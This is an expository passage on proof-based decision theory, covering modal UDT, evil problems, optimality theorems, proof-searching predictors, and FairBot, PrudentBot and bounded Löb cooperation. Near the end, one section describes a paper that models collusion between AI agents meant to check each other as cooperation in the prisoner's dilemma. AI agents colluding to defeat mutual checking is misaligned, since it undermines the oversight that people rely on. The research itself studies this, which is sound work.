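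An extensional problem may still contain boxes that have nothing to do with the agent. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* uses this small universe program:

```
def U():
    if A() == 1:
        if PA is consistent: return 10
        return 0
    return 5
```

Every agent that takes action 1 gets 10, since PA is consistent, but modal UDT takes action 2. If PA proved that action 1 yields 10, the agent would take action 1, and PA could prove that it does. PA would then prove its own consistency, which it cannot do. The agent therefore acts on the theorem that action 2 yields 5. If the programmer adds "PA is consistent" as an axiom, the agent can prove that action 1 yields 10 and takes it.

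### A fair problem that defeats any given theory

In 2012 *Problematic Problems for TDT*, by a forum user called drnickbone, described a problem that looks fair but puts one chosen theory, timeless decision theory (TDT), at a disadvantage. TDT is Yudkowsky's forerunner of UDT, and it one-boxes in Newcomb's problem. In drnickbone's problem, the predictor simulates a TDT agent facing the same problem before the player arrives, and fills the opaque box only if the simulated agent one-boxes. A TDT player reasons that its choice must match the simulated one, so it one-boxes and wins $1,000,000, while a CDT player takes both boxes and wins $1,001,000.

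Fallenstein turned the idea into a theorem.

**Theorem.** For every modal decision theory T with at least two actions and two outcomes, there is a provably extensional problem in which T gets the second-best outcome and some other modal decision theory gets the best.

Fallenstein calls these problems "evil". The construction has four steps:

1. Let B be the action that T takes in the problem we are about to define. The problem gives the best outcome to an agent whose action differs from B, and the second-best outcome to an agent whose action agrees with B.
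2. This definition looks circular, because B depends on the problem and the problem mentions B. But T mentions the problem only inside boxes, so the fixed-point theorem gives a formula for B that contains no letters.
3. The player's own letter occurs only outside boxes, so the problem is provably extensional. The formula for B may contain boxes, but it stays the same whoever plays.
4. When T plays, its action is B, so it gets the second-best outcome. A program that always takes some action other than B gets the best one.

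We can work out B for modal UDT. Let the actions be "left" and "right", tested in that order, and let the outcomes be 10 and 5. When modal UDT itself plays, its action provably agrees with B, so it provably gets 5. The test for "left yields 10" therefore succeeds only if PA proves that the agent doesn't take left. The test for "right yields 10" succeeds only if PA proves that it does take left. The test for "left yields 5" always succeeds. If L is the sentence "modal UDT takes left", then

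L ↔ □¬L ∨ ¬□L.

This is the same equation as for one-boxing in Newcomb's problem. L is true at world 0, false at world 1 and true from world 2 on. In reality, modal UDT takes left and gets 5, while the one-line program `return right` gets 10.

Several commenters on drnickbone's post denied that such problems are fair. One pointed out that anyone can make a bad theory, such as one that picks whichever option comes first in the alphabet, win by writing a scenario that names it. But such a scenario gives players with different theories different prizes for the same action, and drnickbone's problem does not. Another objection is that every player except a TDT agent knows that it isn't the simulated agent, so the players do not have the same information.

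A variant removes that difference. The predictor flips a coin to decide whether to simulate a CDT agent or a TDT agent, so either player might be the simulated one. TDT one-boxes and averages $500,000. CDT two-boxes and averages $501,000, because it finds a full box whenever the coin selects TDT. If TDT imitated CDT, both would get only $1,000, so the best a TDT agent can do is still less than what the CDT agent gets.

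In *A General Counterexample to Any Decision Theory and Some Responses*, Skalse (2021) constructs a similar case for any theory, including theories that use probabilities. A transparent box holds $1,000, and the player may take either that box or an opaque one, but not both. The opaque box is empty if the chosen theory permits taking it and holds $2,000 otherwise. The theory's followers get $1,000 if it recommends the transparent box and nothing if it recommends the opaque one. In both cases, anyone who does the opposite gets $1,000 more. Setting up the boxes requires computing only what the theory recommends, not predicting what the player will do.

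Skalse discusses the reply that players who know which theory they follow assign different probabilities to the outcomes of their actions, and so do not face the same decision problem. This would save the theory but also disqualify Newcomb's problem for players who can predict their own choice. Another reply is that the theory is right to recommend the transparent box, since its followers would get nothing if it recommended the opaque one.

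Evil problems are fair under Fallenstein's definition, so no modal decision theory can match every rival in every fair problem. Finding such a theory would require a narrower definition of fairness.

### The optimality theorem

Modal UDT does badly in its evil problem because PA cannot prove L, and so cannot prove what left and right pay. A stronger theory can. Fallenstein, Soares and Kenny Easwaran first proved an optimality result for agents with a limit on proof length, and Fallenstein then proved this version for modal UDT:

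The optimality theorem is that for every provably extensional problem there is a true sentence φ such that modal UDT, searching for proofs in PA with φ as an extra axiom, gets the best outcome any agent can get.

PA with the extra axiom φ proves a sentence Q if and only if PA alone proves φ → Q, so the same logic can express provability in the stronger theory as □(φ → Q).

For each action i, let f(i) be the outcome of the program that always takes i. Let φ be the sentence "the program that always takes action 1 gets f(1), the program that always takes action 2 gets f(2)", and so on for every action. φ is true by construction. Let j* be the best of these outcomes, and i* the first action that yields it. Because the problem is extensional, every agent that takes an action i gets f(i), so no agent can do better than j*.

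The proof has two halves.

1. *The search reaches a good enough theorem.* Reason in PA with the axiom φ, and suppose that the agent takes i*. Its action then agrees with that of the program that always takes i*. By extensionality, both get the same outcome, and by φ that outcome is j*. So "if I take i*, I get j*" is a theorem, and the search stops there at the latest.
2. *No earlier theorem misleads the agent.* Suppose the search stops earlier, at a proof that some action i′ yields an outcome j′. The agent then takes i′. Since PA is sound and φ is true, the theorem is true, so the agent really gets j′. This cannot be better than j*. The only other possibility is that j′ equals j* and i′ comes before i* on the list, but i* was the first action that yields j*. So the search does not stop earlier.

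The two theorems do not conflict, because we construct an evil problem to defeat an agent that is already fixed, including its axioms, whereas in the optimality theorem we fix the problem first and then choose an axiom for the agent.

The sentence ¬□□⊥, which means that PA does not prove its own inconsistency, is true from world 2 on. In the example with left and right, PA with this sentence added as an axiom proves L, and therefore proves that right yields 10. Modal UDT with this stronger theory takes right and gets 10.

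But this stronger agent has an evil problem of its own. In that problem, its formula for taking left is true at worlds 0, 1 and 2, false at world 3, and true from world 4 on. In reality it takes left and gets 5, as the weaker agent did in the original evil problem. Left yields 5 and right yields 10 in both problems, but proving this requires stronger axioms in the new one.

Paul Christiano suggested a stronger theorem. Let T be any modal decision theory, and let φ be a true sentence. Suppose that PA with the axiom φ proves which action T takes in a provably extensional problem and which outcome T gets. Then modal UDT with the same axiom does at least as well as T on that problem.

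In Fallenstein's proof, if the theory proves that T takes i and gets j, then by extensionality it also proves that any agent taking i gets j. So "if I take i, I get j" is a theorem, and modal UDT stops its search there or at a theorem about an outcome at least as good. Soundness again guarantees that the agent gets the outcome it proved. The original theorem is the special case in which T always takes the best action.

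Fallenstein and Marcello Herreshoff then found that the axiom need not mention the problem. PA+1 is PA with the added axiom "PA is consistent", PA+2 is PA+1 with the added axiom "PA+1 is consistent", and so on. In the tables, PA+n excludes the worlds below n. The sentences that state the payoffs contain no letters, so their truth values stop changing at some world. If n is at least the number of that world, PA+n proves every true payoff sentence. So for every provably extensional problem, modal UDT gets the best outcome with PA+n for a large enough n. Fallenstein checked that the same holds for the version with an explicit chicken rule.

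### Does the axiom give away the answer?

In the original proof, φ lists the utility of each action. A programmer who already knew that list could hard-code the best action, so the theorem may seem to assume everything it is supposed to prove.

A proof-based agent can choose badly even when the payoff of every action is provable. In the 5-and-10 problem, PA proves the payoffs of both actions, yet Benson-Tilsen's agent takes the 5 if its lists are in the wrong order. The second half of the optimality proof rules out this kind of failure for modal UDT in every provably extensional problem.

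The version with consistency axioms answers more of the objection. Anyone who believes that PA is sound should also accept PA+1, PA+2 and so on, whatever problem the agent faces. The programmer only has to choose n, and for a given problem in provability logic, the tables give a suitable n after finitely many rows. But the programmer has to know the problem first. No single n is enough for all fair problems, because for every n there is an evil problem for modal UDT with PA+n.

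Christiano's version suggests the more modest claim that modal UDT never loses to a rival whose behaviour it can prove. One commenter on the evil problems argued similarly that a rival that wins there has thought for longer than the UDT agent but is no wiser, and that the UDT agent would do as well if told what the rival had decided. This is a good description of a rival that works out the prediction, but less so of the program `return right`, which proves nothing and wins only because its programmer picked the winning action.

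The theorem also compares modal UDT only with other agents. Fallenstein acknowledges that we really care about how an agent's action compares with what the same agent would have got by acting differently, but this is harder to analyse. The two comparisons give different results on evil problems. Other agents get 10 by taking right, but modal UDT provably gets 5 whatever it does, because the prediction is about modal UDT and always matches its action. Modal UDT has therefore made no mistake when judged against its own alternatives. Skalse considers a similar defence for a theory that recommends the transparent box.

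### Predictors that search for proofs

The optimality theorem covers universes that run the agent. Patrick LaVictoire showed that nothing similar holds for universes that predict the agent by searching for proofs about it. Let the agent have two actions, a and b, and consider two universes:

- In universe 1, the good outcome occurs exactly if PA proves that the agent takes a.
- In universe 2, the good outcome occurs exactly if PA proves that the agent takes b.

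The program `return a` gets the good outcome in universe 1, and `return b` gets it in universe 2, but no modal decision theory gets it in both.

The reason is that a modal decision theory mentions the universe only inside boxes, and every box is true at world 0 of the tables. The agent therefore takes the same action at world 0 in both universes. If that action is a, then "the agent takes b" is false at world 0 in universe 2, so PA does not prove it, and the agent gets the bad outcome even if it takes b in reality. If that action is b, the agent fails in universe 1 for the same reason.

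Giving the agent extra axioms does not help, because a search in a stronger theory is still expressed by a boxed formula, □(φ → Q), which is true at world 0. In an evil problem, the agent lacks a fact that a stronger theory could prove. Here, the agent could have all the facts and take the right action, and still lose because PA can't prove that it takes that action.

One might hope to solve this by giving the predictor a stronger theory. *PA+100 cannot always predict modal UDT* describes a universe where even PA+100 is not strong enough:

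```
def U():
    if A() == a:
        if PA+100 proves "A() = b": return 10
        return 0
    return 5
```

Modal UDT first looks for a proof that a yields 10. If it found one, the agent would take a, and PA+100 would prove the false sentence that the agent takes b. Since PA+100 is sound, the search fails, and the agent takes b because b provably yields 5. Yet PA+100 does not prove that the agent takes b. At worlds 0 to 100, PA+100 counts as proving everything, so "a yields 10" holds there and the agent takes a at every world up to 101. PA+100 excludes only the worlds below 100, so it cannot rule out that the agent takes a. PA+102 could prove that this agent takes b, but if U() used PA+102 instead, the agent would take a at every world up to 103.

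Swapping the payoffs 10 and 0 in this program makes modal UDT fail in a different way. The program `return a` now gets 10. To prove that a yields 10, modal UDT would need PA to prove that PA+100 has no proof that the agent takes b. PA cannot prove that any sentence is unprovable, so modal UDT takes b and gets 5. This time the prediction from PA+100 is correct.

LaVictoire had made two conjectures about "escalating" modal UDT, which uses PA+1 for its first search, PA+2 for its second, and so on, so that later searches can prove that earlier ones failed. The first was that a predictor with a strong enough theory would always be right about this agent, and the second was that the agent would choose the best action given a correct prediction. Each of the post's two programs refutes one of these conjectures.

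The agent cannot win in both of LaVictoire's universes even if they use PA+100 in place of PA. A commenter on the post thought it could, by taking one action if its proof search succeeded and the other if it failed. But at worlds 0 to 100 the good outcome occurs in both universes, so at world 100 the agent's searches have the same results and it takes the same action in both. For the agent to win in both, PA+100 would have to prove that it takes a in universe 1 and b in universe 2, and one of these statements is false at world 100.

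Newcomb's problem runs into the same difficulty if the predictor fills the opaque box only when PA proves that the agent one-boxes. Fallenstein and Soares wrote a program to calculate what modal UDT does in such cases. It contradicted a result they thought they had proved on a whiteboard, and they then found a mistake in their proof. The corrected result is that modal UDT takes its default action. If the agent tests one-boxing before two-boxing, the table looks like this:

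| World | Opaque box | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | full | one-box |
| 1 | full | two-box |
| 2 | empty | two-box |
| 3 | empty | one-box |
| 4 onwards | empty | default |

In reality, all the agent's tests fail. With two-boxing as its default it gets 1,000, and with one-boxing as its default it gets nothing. A program that simply returns "one-box" gets 1,000,000.

### Agents that can simulate their predictor

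Gary Drescher posed an informal version of this difficulty, known as "agent simulates predictor". The predictor in Newcomb's problem has little computing power but understands how the agent's decision theory works. The agent has enough power to simulate the predictor in full, so it works out the prediction, regards it as settled and takes both boxes. The predictor can foresee this by general reasoning and leaves the opaque box empty, so the agent's extra computing power seems to have lost it money.

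Slepnev gave a formal model in 2011, and *agents that can predict their newcomb predictor* analyses two cases. In each case, one party searches all proofs in PA, while the other searches only proofs up to some large length N, but in ZFC, which proves that PA is sound. The cases differ only in which party does which search. Both use the lemma that if a program provably halts within N steps, then ZFC has a short proof that the program returns 1 exactly if PA proves that it returns 1. This holds because PA can derive the whole run, and ZFC can prove that the result PA derives is correct.

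*The agent uses ZFC and the predictor uses PA.* The agent can prove by the lemma that the predictor will be right. It first looks for a proof that some action yields 1,001,000, and finds none if ZFC is consistent. It then proves that one-boxing yields 1,000,000, so it one-boxes. Because the agent's run is finite, PA proves that it one-boxes, and the predictor fills the box.

*The agent uses PA and the predictor uses ZFC.* The predictor's run is finite, so PA can prove what the opaque box contains. If the box is full, PA proves that two-boxing yields 1,001,000. If it is empty, the highest payoff PA can prove is 1,000, also from two-boxing. The agent therefore two-boxes in either case. ZFC has a short proof that it will, so the predictor leaves the box empty and the agent gets 1,000.

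A comment on the post partly defends the two-boxing agent. PA does not prove that ZFC is consistent, so the agent has no proof that the predictor is reliable and is arguably right to take both boxes. The commenter still found it worrying that PA proves that one-boxing yields nothing and does not prove that it yields 1,000,000.

The result doesn't depend on the details of the length limit. Based on an idea of Jessica Taylor's, *agent simulates predictor using second level oracles* replaces the limited search in ZFC with a halting oracle for ZFC. It also replaces PA with PA+Π1, which adds to PA, as axioms, all true sentences of the form "every number n has property F", where a finite calculation can check F for each n. "PA is consistent" is one such sentence, since it means that no number codes a PA proof of a contradiction. The agent again one-boxes if it has ZFC and the predictor has PA+Π1,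 and two-boxes if they swap theories. *PA+100 cannot always predict modal UDT* suggests using PA+Π1 to build a predictor that is always right about modal UDT. Such a predictor can settle every test the agent makes, because the claim that a given sentence has no proof in PA also has the required form.

Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, describe a game of Slepnev's in which being the better predictor is also a disadvantage. A human and a proof-based agent that can fully simulate the human each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives their own number in dollars. Otherwise both get nothing. The human doesn't know in detail how the agent works but has heard that it predicts people very well, and so writes 9. The agent proves that the human writes 9, so it writes 1, its best reply. The human gets $9 and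 the agent gets $1. The optimality theorem doesn't apply, because the human chose 9 based on the agent's reputation as a predictor and might have written a smaller number against an agent that could not simulate people.

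## Löb's theorem in games between agents that read each other's code

The predictors that defeated modal UDT searched for proofs about the agent's action. A player in the prisoner's dilemma can likewise search for proofs about its opponent's action, and if both players do so, they can end up cooperating because of Löb's theorem. Suppose each player is a program that receives the other's source code, and they play only once. The payoffs are the same as in the dilemma against a copy, from 3 for defecting against a cooperator down to 0 for cooperating with a defector.

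J. V. Howard and R. Preston McAfee each described a program that cooperates only if the opponent's source code is identical to its own. Barasz and colleagues call it CliqueBot. Two copies of CliqueBot cooperate, and no defector can exploit them, but adding a comment to one copy's code makes both defect. A program could instead run the opponent's code to see what it does, but two programs that did this to each other would never finish.

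### FairBot

FairBot cooperates if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with it:

```
def FairBot(X):
    if PA proves "X(FairBot) = C": return C
    return D
```

Here C means cooperating, D means defecting, and X(FairBot) is the action that X takes on receiving FairBot's source code. Barasz and colleagues call a program unexploitable if it never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it. If PA is sound, FairBot is unexploitable, because it cooperates only when PA proves that the opponent does too.

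When two FairBots meet, each seems to need the other to go first. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection both look consistent, as truth and falsity did for Henkin's sentence. Slepnev first proved, in an unpublished draft, that they cooperate. Let P be the sentence "the first FairBot cooperates with the second" and Q the sentence "the second cooperates with the first". This proof does not assume that the two have the same code:

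| Line | PA proves | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | □Q → P | code of the first FairBot |
| 2 | □P → Q | code of the second FairBot |
| 3 | □(P ∧ Q) → (□P ∧ □Q) | a proof of both sentences yields a proof of each |
| 4 | □(P ∧ Q) → (P ∧ Q) | lines 1 to 3 |
| 5 | P ∧ Q | line 4, Löb's theorem |

Both searches therefore succeed, and each FairBot gets 2.

The theorem leads to cooperation here only because FairBot cooperates when its search succeeds. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) studies CUPOD ("cooperate unless proof of defection"), a program that defects if it finds a proof that its opponent defects, and otherwise cooperates. Exchanging the two actions in the table turns the same five lines into a proof that two CUPODs defect against each other. Many readers had expected CUPOD to reach mutual cooperation more easily than FairBot, since it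 never exploits anyone.

FairBots can cooperate even if their programmers used different languages or encoded proofs as numbers in different ways. They can also cooperate when they search for proofs in theories that contradict each other, such as PA with the axiom "PA is inconsistent" and PA+1, which has the axiom "PA is consistent". Each theory proves everything that PA proves, so the five-line proof still works in PA and both searches find the result.

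Protection from exploitation is less robust, because it requires a sound theory. Suppose an opponent searches for a PA proof of 0 = 1 and cooperates only if it finds one. It will defect, but PA with the axiom "PA is inconsistent" proves that it cooperates. A FairBot that used this theory would cooperate and get 0.

### PrudentBot

FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, the program that always cooperates. This gives it 2, when it could have had 3 by defecting. PrudentBot avoids this by also testing how the opponent treats DefectBot, the program that always defects:

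```
def PrudentBot(X):
    if PA proves "X(PrudentBot) = C"
            and PA+1 proves "X(DefectBot) = D":
        return C
    return D
```

Barasz and colleagues prove that PrudentBot is unexploitable, cooperates with itself and with FairBot, and defects against CooperateBot. CooperateBot fails PrudentBot's second test because it cooperates with DefectBot.

FairBot passes the second test only because PrudentBot runs it in PA+1. FairBot defects against DefectBot because PA has no proof that DefectBot cooperates. PA never proves that a proof is missing, but PA+1 can do so here. PA proves that DefectBot defects, so a proof that it cooperates would make PA inconsistent, which PA+1 rules out. PrudentBot then cooperates with FairBot if and only if PA proves that FairBot cooperates in return, so the argument for two FairBots applies. If PrudentBot ran both tests in PA, it could not cooperate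 even with a copy of itself.

Barasz and colleagues use a deliberately silly example to argue against treating FairBot's generosity towards CooperateBot as a virtue. Someone with a cold would normally stay at home to avoid infecting others. The virus could have mutated into a form that put its host in hospital, where it would have had a small chance of causing an outbreak, but it didn't. With suitable payoffs, this is a prisoner's dilemma in which the virus plays CooperateBot, yet nobody feels obliged to go out and infect their friends in return. The virus's behaviour does not depend on any prediction of what its host will do.

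According to *Modal combat for games other than the prisoner's dilemma*, FairBot and PrudentBot also form a strong Nash equilibrium, which means that neither player can gain by submitting a different program alone, and they can't both gain by switching together. Since both programs are unexploitable, a player who replaces one of them can't get more than 2 against the other. The ordinary prisoner's dilemma has no strong Nash equilibrium, because two defectors would both gain by switching to cooperation.

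But no program is best against every opponent. This is true even among "modal agents", whose actions depend only on what they can prove about the opponent's behaviour towards them and towards simpler modal agents. If two modal agents act differently against the same modal agent, some third modal agent cooperates with one and defects against the other. For example, TrollBot cooperates only with programs that provably cooperate with DefectBot, so it cooperates with CooperateBot and defects against PrudentBot. Barasz and colleagues also describe a series of slower FairBots, whose cooperation can be proved only in stronger and stronger theories. Any modal agent that defects against DefectBot can reach mutual cooperation with only finitely many of them.

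### Modal UDT against FairBot

FairBot searches for a proof of one sentence about its opponent's action and does not use the payoffs. Its programmer has decided in advance that cooperation is the right response to such a proof. Modal UDT instead searches for proofs of statements about its own action, such as "if I cooperate, I get 2". Although this procedure is more general, it does not discover that cooperating with FairBot is the better choice.

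Let A be the sentence "the agent cooperates with FairBot". FairBot cooperates if and only if □A is true. The agent therefore gets 3 for defecting and 2 for cooperating if □A is true, and otherwise gets 1 for defecting and 0 for cooperating. Suppose the agent tests the payoffs from 3 down to 0 and, for each payoff, tries defection first. The world-by-world method gives this table:

| World | FairBot | First test that succeeds | Agent | Payoff |
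|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | cooperates | defecting yields 3 | defects | 3 |
| 1 | defects | defecting yields 3 | defects | 1 |
| 2 | defects | cooperating yields 3 | cooperates | 0 |
| 3 onwards | defects | cooperating yields 0 | cooperates | 0 |

In reality the agent cooperates while FairBot defects, so the agent gets 0, the worst possible payoff. DefectBot would get 1 against FairBot, and CooperateBot would get 2.

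The failure comes from which conditionals PA can prove:

- *If I defect, I get 1.* This amounts to ¬A → ¬□A, which is equivalent to the reflection sentence □A → A. By Löb's theorem, PA proves it only if PA proves A. Since A is false at worlds 0 and 1, PA does not prove A, and so the agent can't prove what it would get by defecting.
- *If I cooperate, I get 2.* This amounts to A → □A. It is false in reality, because the agent does cooperate but PA does not prove that it will.
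- *If I cooperate, I get 0.* This amounts to A → ¬□A, which PA does prove. If PA were inconsistent, every test would succeed and the agent would defect, and PA can prove this. A proof of A would therefore yield a proof that PA is consistent. By Gödel's second theorem PA would then be inconsistent, and the agent would defect. So if the agent cooperates, PA has no proof of A, and FairBot defects.

The agent cooperates because cooperation is the only action whose payoff it can prove. The theorem it acts on is true, and the agent gets a payoff of 0, as proved.

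Testing cooperation first helps only a little. The actions then follow the same pattern as in Newcomb's problem with a predictor that searches for PA proofs. In reality every test fails, so the agent takes its default action, which yields a payoff of 1 if the default is to defect and 0 if it is to cooperate.

A theorem of Barasz and colleagues shows that no search order can make FairBot cooperate with modal UDT. Suppose a modal agent considers only how its opponent acts towards it, not towards other agents. If PA proves that this agent cooperates with FairBot, then PA also proves that it cooperates with CooperateBot. This is because FairBot will find the proof and cooperate, and PA can prove this too. Both opponents then provably cooperate, so the agent must treat them alike.

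Modal UDT is an agent of this kind, and it defects against CooperateBot because it can prove that defecting yields 3. PA therefore cannot prove that Modal UDT cooperates with FairBot, so FairBot defects. PrudentBot can exploit CooperateBot and still cooperate with FairBot because its second test, which checks how the opponent plays against DefectBot, distinguishes the two.

When modal UDT plays the dilemma against a copy of itself, the other player's action is A instead of □A. "If I cooperate, I get 2" is then a tautology, so modal UDT cooperates and gets 2. If it tries defection first, its equation is A ↔ ¬□A, so PA still can't prove that it cooperates. The copy cooperates anyway because it runs the same code, whereas FairBot would have needed that proof.

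### Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length

FairBot's search has no length limit, so a real computer could not run it. Let FairBot_k be the version that checks only proofs of at most k characters and defects if it finds none. As with Demski and Garrabrant's agent in the 5-and-10 problem, we need the bounded version of Löb's theorem to guarantee that the proof is short enough for FairBot_k to find.

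In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, Critch (2016) reports asking dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what FairBot_k does against itself when k is very large. All of them gave either the wrong answer or an invalid argument for the right one. The usual mistake was to expect both searches to end without finding a proof and both programs to defect.

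Let □_k P mean "P has a proof of at most k characters", let p(k) be a statement about the number k, and let f be a computable function.

**Bounded Löb theorem.** Suppose the proof system proves that, for every k, if p(k) has a proof of at most f(k) characters, then p(k) is true. Then the system proves p(k) for all k above some threshold.

The theorem makes three assumptions about proof length:

- The system can represent every computable function, write the number k in roughly log k characters, and use abbreviations within a proof.
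- A computable function E limits the cost of verifying a proof inside the system. If P has a proof of at most k characters, then □_k P has one of at most E(k) characters. The system can also prove this in the form □_k P → □_E(k) □_k P.
- f(k) grows faster than E(c log k) for every constant c.

The second assumption adds proof lengths to provability conditions 1 and 3. Critch considers it reasonable to expect E(k) to be roughly proportional to k in a practical theorem prover. In that case, f(k) only has to grow faster than log k.

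The proof adapts the proof of Löb's theorem. For each k, let S(k) be a sentence that amounts to "if this sentence has a proof of at most g(k) characters, then p(k)". The function g grows faster than log k, but slowly enough that E(g(k)) grows more slowly than f(k).

1. If S(k) has a proof of at most g(k) characters, one can extend it to a proof of p(k) of at most f(k) characters, provided k is large enough. The theorem's hypothesis then gives p(k).
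2. Step 1 establishes exactly what S(k) states. The system can carry it out for all large k at once, in a single proof of fixed length.
3. To get S(k) for a particular k, one only has to add a few lines that mention k, which takes roughly log k characters. For large enough k the whole proof fits within g(k) characters, and p(k) follows from step 1.

For FairBot_k, let p(k) be "FairBot_k cooperates with its copy" and let f(k) = k. If FairBot_k finds a proof of p(k), it cooperates, which makes p(k) true. So two copies cooperate once k is large enough.

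Critch extends the result to different programs with different limits, as long as each cooperates whenever it finds a proof that the other cooperates. Each program must search further when its opponent's code is longer. For example, if E is linear and the opponent's code has ℓ characters, raising the limit from k to k + 7ℓ² is enough. Any two such programs cooperate once both values of k are large enough.

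In 2026 the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol found a gap in the published proof of the bounded theorem. Levine reports that Critch corrected the theorem's hypothesis on July 28. The 2016 proof relies on f(k) eventually exceeding certain other lengths and treats this as a theorem of the proof system, but a system need not prove every true inequality between computable functions. Levine calls the required condition "internal domination", which suggests that the system itself must prove that f(k) outgrows the other lengths.

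### A machine-checked theory of bounded agents

In November 2026, *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* specified a proof system for the theory of bounded agents. The system is PA with one constant for each action and an axiom that one constant is 0 and the other is 1, without specifying which. The paper calls FairBot_k "DupocBot", short for "defect unless proof of cooperation", and proves that two DupocBots cooperate for all large enough k.

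Critch, Dennis and Russell assumed that the work needed to verify a proof inside the system is proportional to the proof's length. The paper also shows that a weaker bound, which it proves for the new system, is enough. This bound is a polynomial of degree 16. It suffices because the argument only has to verify proofs whose length is at most a fixed power of log k, and the sixteenth power of such a length is still far below k when k is large.

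The formalization of these results in the proof checker Lean has about 159,000 lines of code, of which about 96,000 establish the bound on verifying proofs. AI agents wrote most of the code, but Lean checks every proof. The formalization doesn't give a numerical value of k above which two DupocBots cooperate.

#### DupocBot against CUPOD

Critch, Dennis and Russell had conjectured that DupocBot defects and CUPOD cooperates when they play each other with the same large k. The two programs look like mirror images, which suggests an argument from symmetry. But the argument had a flaw, because exchanging C and D in the programs does not exchange them inside the proof checker. The new system treats the two constants symmetrically, which makes the argument valid:

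1. Exchanging the two constants throughout a proof gives another proof of the same length.
2. So DupocBot's search succeeds against CUPOD exactly if CUPOD's search succeeds against DupocBot.
3. DupocBot cooperates if its search succeeds, and CUPOD defects if its search succeeds, so they take opposite actions.
4. DupocBot never cooperates with a defector, so it must be the one that defects.

This proves the conjecture for every k, not just large k, but only for this proof system. In a system that represents the two actions differently, a proof about C might have no counterpart of the same length about D.

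#### A conditional that makes itself true

The paper also refutes an example from the earlier work about DIMCID, a program that defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent defects". Critch, Dennis and Russell had stated that DIMCID cooperates with CooperateBot, but it defects against every program if k is large enough.

Suppose there is a short proof that DIMCID defects. The conditional then has a false antecedent, so it is also provable, and DIMCID defects. The bounded Löb theorem then implies that such a proof exists. An agent in the 5-and-10 problem takes the 5 in the same way, except that its vacuous conditional is about a payoff instead of the opponent's action.

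#### Proving that a search fails

PrudentBot is harder to adapt to a length limit than FairBot, because its second test may require a proof that another program's search fails, and such a proof can be longer than the search limit. For example, a program might search up to length k for a proof that it defects against its own copy, cooperate if it finds one, and otherwise defect. A sound system can't contain such a proof of length k or less, since the program would find it and cooperate. The program therefore defects, but any proof that it does must be longer than k.

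The unlimited PrudentBot avoids this difficulty by running its second test in PA+1. The bounded version in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* uses the same system and limit k for both tests. Two such PrudentBots cooperate if the proof needed for the second test fits within k characters, and otherwise they defect. The same is true of PrudentBot against DupocBot.

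Nobody knows whether the proof fits. If it does, the system can prove in about k characters that no proof of about k characters ends in a contradiction, and whether it can do this is an open question about proof length. Nine of the 78 pairings of the twelve programs in the paper's main table have outcomes that depend on this kind of question.

This is consistent with Barasz and colleagues, who wrote that bounded versions of their theorems hold "with the right parameters". A much higher limit for the second test would leave room to check every short proof one by one.

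#### Programs with partial information

All these programs read the opponent's complete code. The paper also uses cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma to model collusion between AI agents that are supposed to check each other. In this model, programs have only probabilities for which opponent they face. A program cooperates if it assigns a high enough probability to opponents with which it would cooperate if their identity were certain. DupocBot is then no longer guaranteed to avoid exploitation, because the actual opponent may be one to which it assigned a low probability.

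In simulations with eight programs, more information about the opponent's identity led to more cooperation. In one set of runs, programs cooperated only if this probability was at least 80%. Every equilibrium was mutual defection when the information removed 47% of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity, but at 48% a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared, and every simulated population reached it.

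These simulations rest on the assumption that the proofs of failed searches do not fit within the limit. Under the opposite assumption, populations still reached full cooperation when the programs had enough information, but there was no longer a single threshold.

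## When the agent concludes that a good action is bad

The chicken rule and the search from the best outcome down protect an agent from theorems about an action that PA derives by first proving that the agent will not take it. But PA can also prove that a good action leads to a bad outcome without proving that the agent avoids it, and neither repair removes these theorems.

### A better action that modal UDT refuses

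Fallenstein's example is a variant of the 5-and-10 problem in which the better action pays unless PA proves that the agent does not take it:

```
def U():
    if A() == 1:
        if PA proves "A() ≠ 1": return 0
        return 10
    return 5
```

If PA is sound, it never proves A() ≠ 1 for an agent that takes action 1, so every agent that takes action 1 gets 10. The program `return 1` therefore gets 10, but modal UDT takes action 2 and gets 5.

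To prove this, let A be the sentence "the agent takes action 1", and let D be the sentence A → □¬A, "if the agent takes action 1, PA proves that it does not".

1. Suppose PA proves D. Taking action 1 yields 0 whenever □¬A is true, so PA also proves that action 1 yields 0.
2. Suppose also that the agent takes action 1. PA proves from the text of U() that action 2 yields 5, and the agent's search would have stopped there at the latest. So the agent must first have found a proof that action 1 yields 10 or that it yields 5.
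3. PA then proves two different outcomes for action 1, so it proves ¬A.
4. So if PA proves D, D is true. PA can carry out this argument, which means that it proves □D → D. By Löb's theorem it proves D, and therefore that action 1 yields 0.

If the agent did take action 1, D would give a PA proof that it does not, and PA would be unsound. So the agent takes action 2. The table for an agent that tests action 1 first agrees:

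| World | First test that succeeds | Action | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | action 1 yields 10 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | action 2 yields 10 | 2 | 5 |
| 2 onwards | action 2 yields 5 | 2 | 5 |

Testing action 2 first doesn't help. The agent then takes action 1 only at world 1, and action 1 yields 0 there too.

The optimality theorem does not cover this problem, because U() mentions the agent inside a box. Fallenstein thought the problem was probably not provably extensional but had not checked. The tables show that it is not. The agent `return 1` and an agent that takes action 1 exactly if PA is consistent both take action 1 at world 1. But PA counts there as proving that the second agent does not take action 1, so the first gets 10 and the second gets 0.

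Modal UDT takes action 1 at every world and gets 10 if it tests action 1 first and searches for proofs in the stronger theory PA+1. But if the universe program also searches in PA+1, the agent again refuses action 1.

### Worlds in which arithmetic is inconsistent

Modal UDT goes wrong because of the models it uses to evaluate the consequences of action 1. A model of PA is any structure in which all of PA's axioms are true. The ordinary natural numbers are one model. Others, called nonstandard models, also contain "numbers" larger than all the ordinary ones. By Gödel's completeness theorem, PA proves a sentence exactly when the sentence is true in every model of PA.

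The sentence □P means that some number codes a proof of P. A nonstandard model has additional numbers, and one of them may fit this description even though it codes no real, finite proof. "PA proves 0 = 1" is therefore true in some models of PA, even though PA is consistent. The numbered worlds in the tables stand for nonstandard models, and world 0 stands for those where "PA proves 0 = 1" is true.

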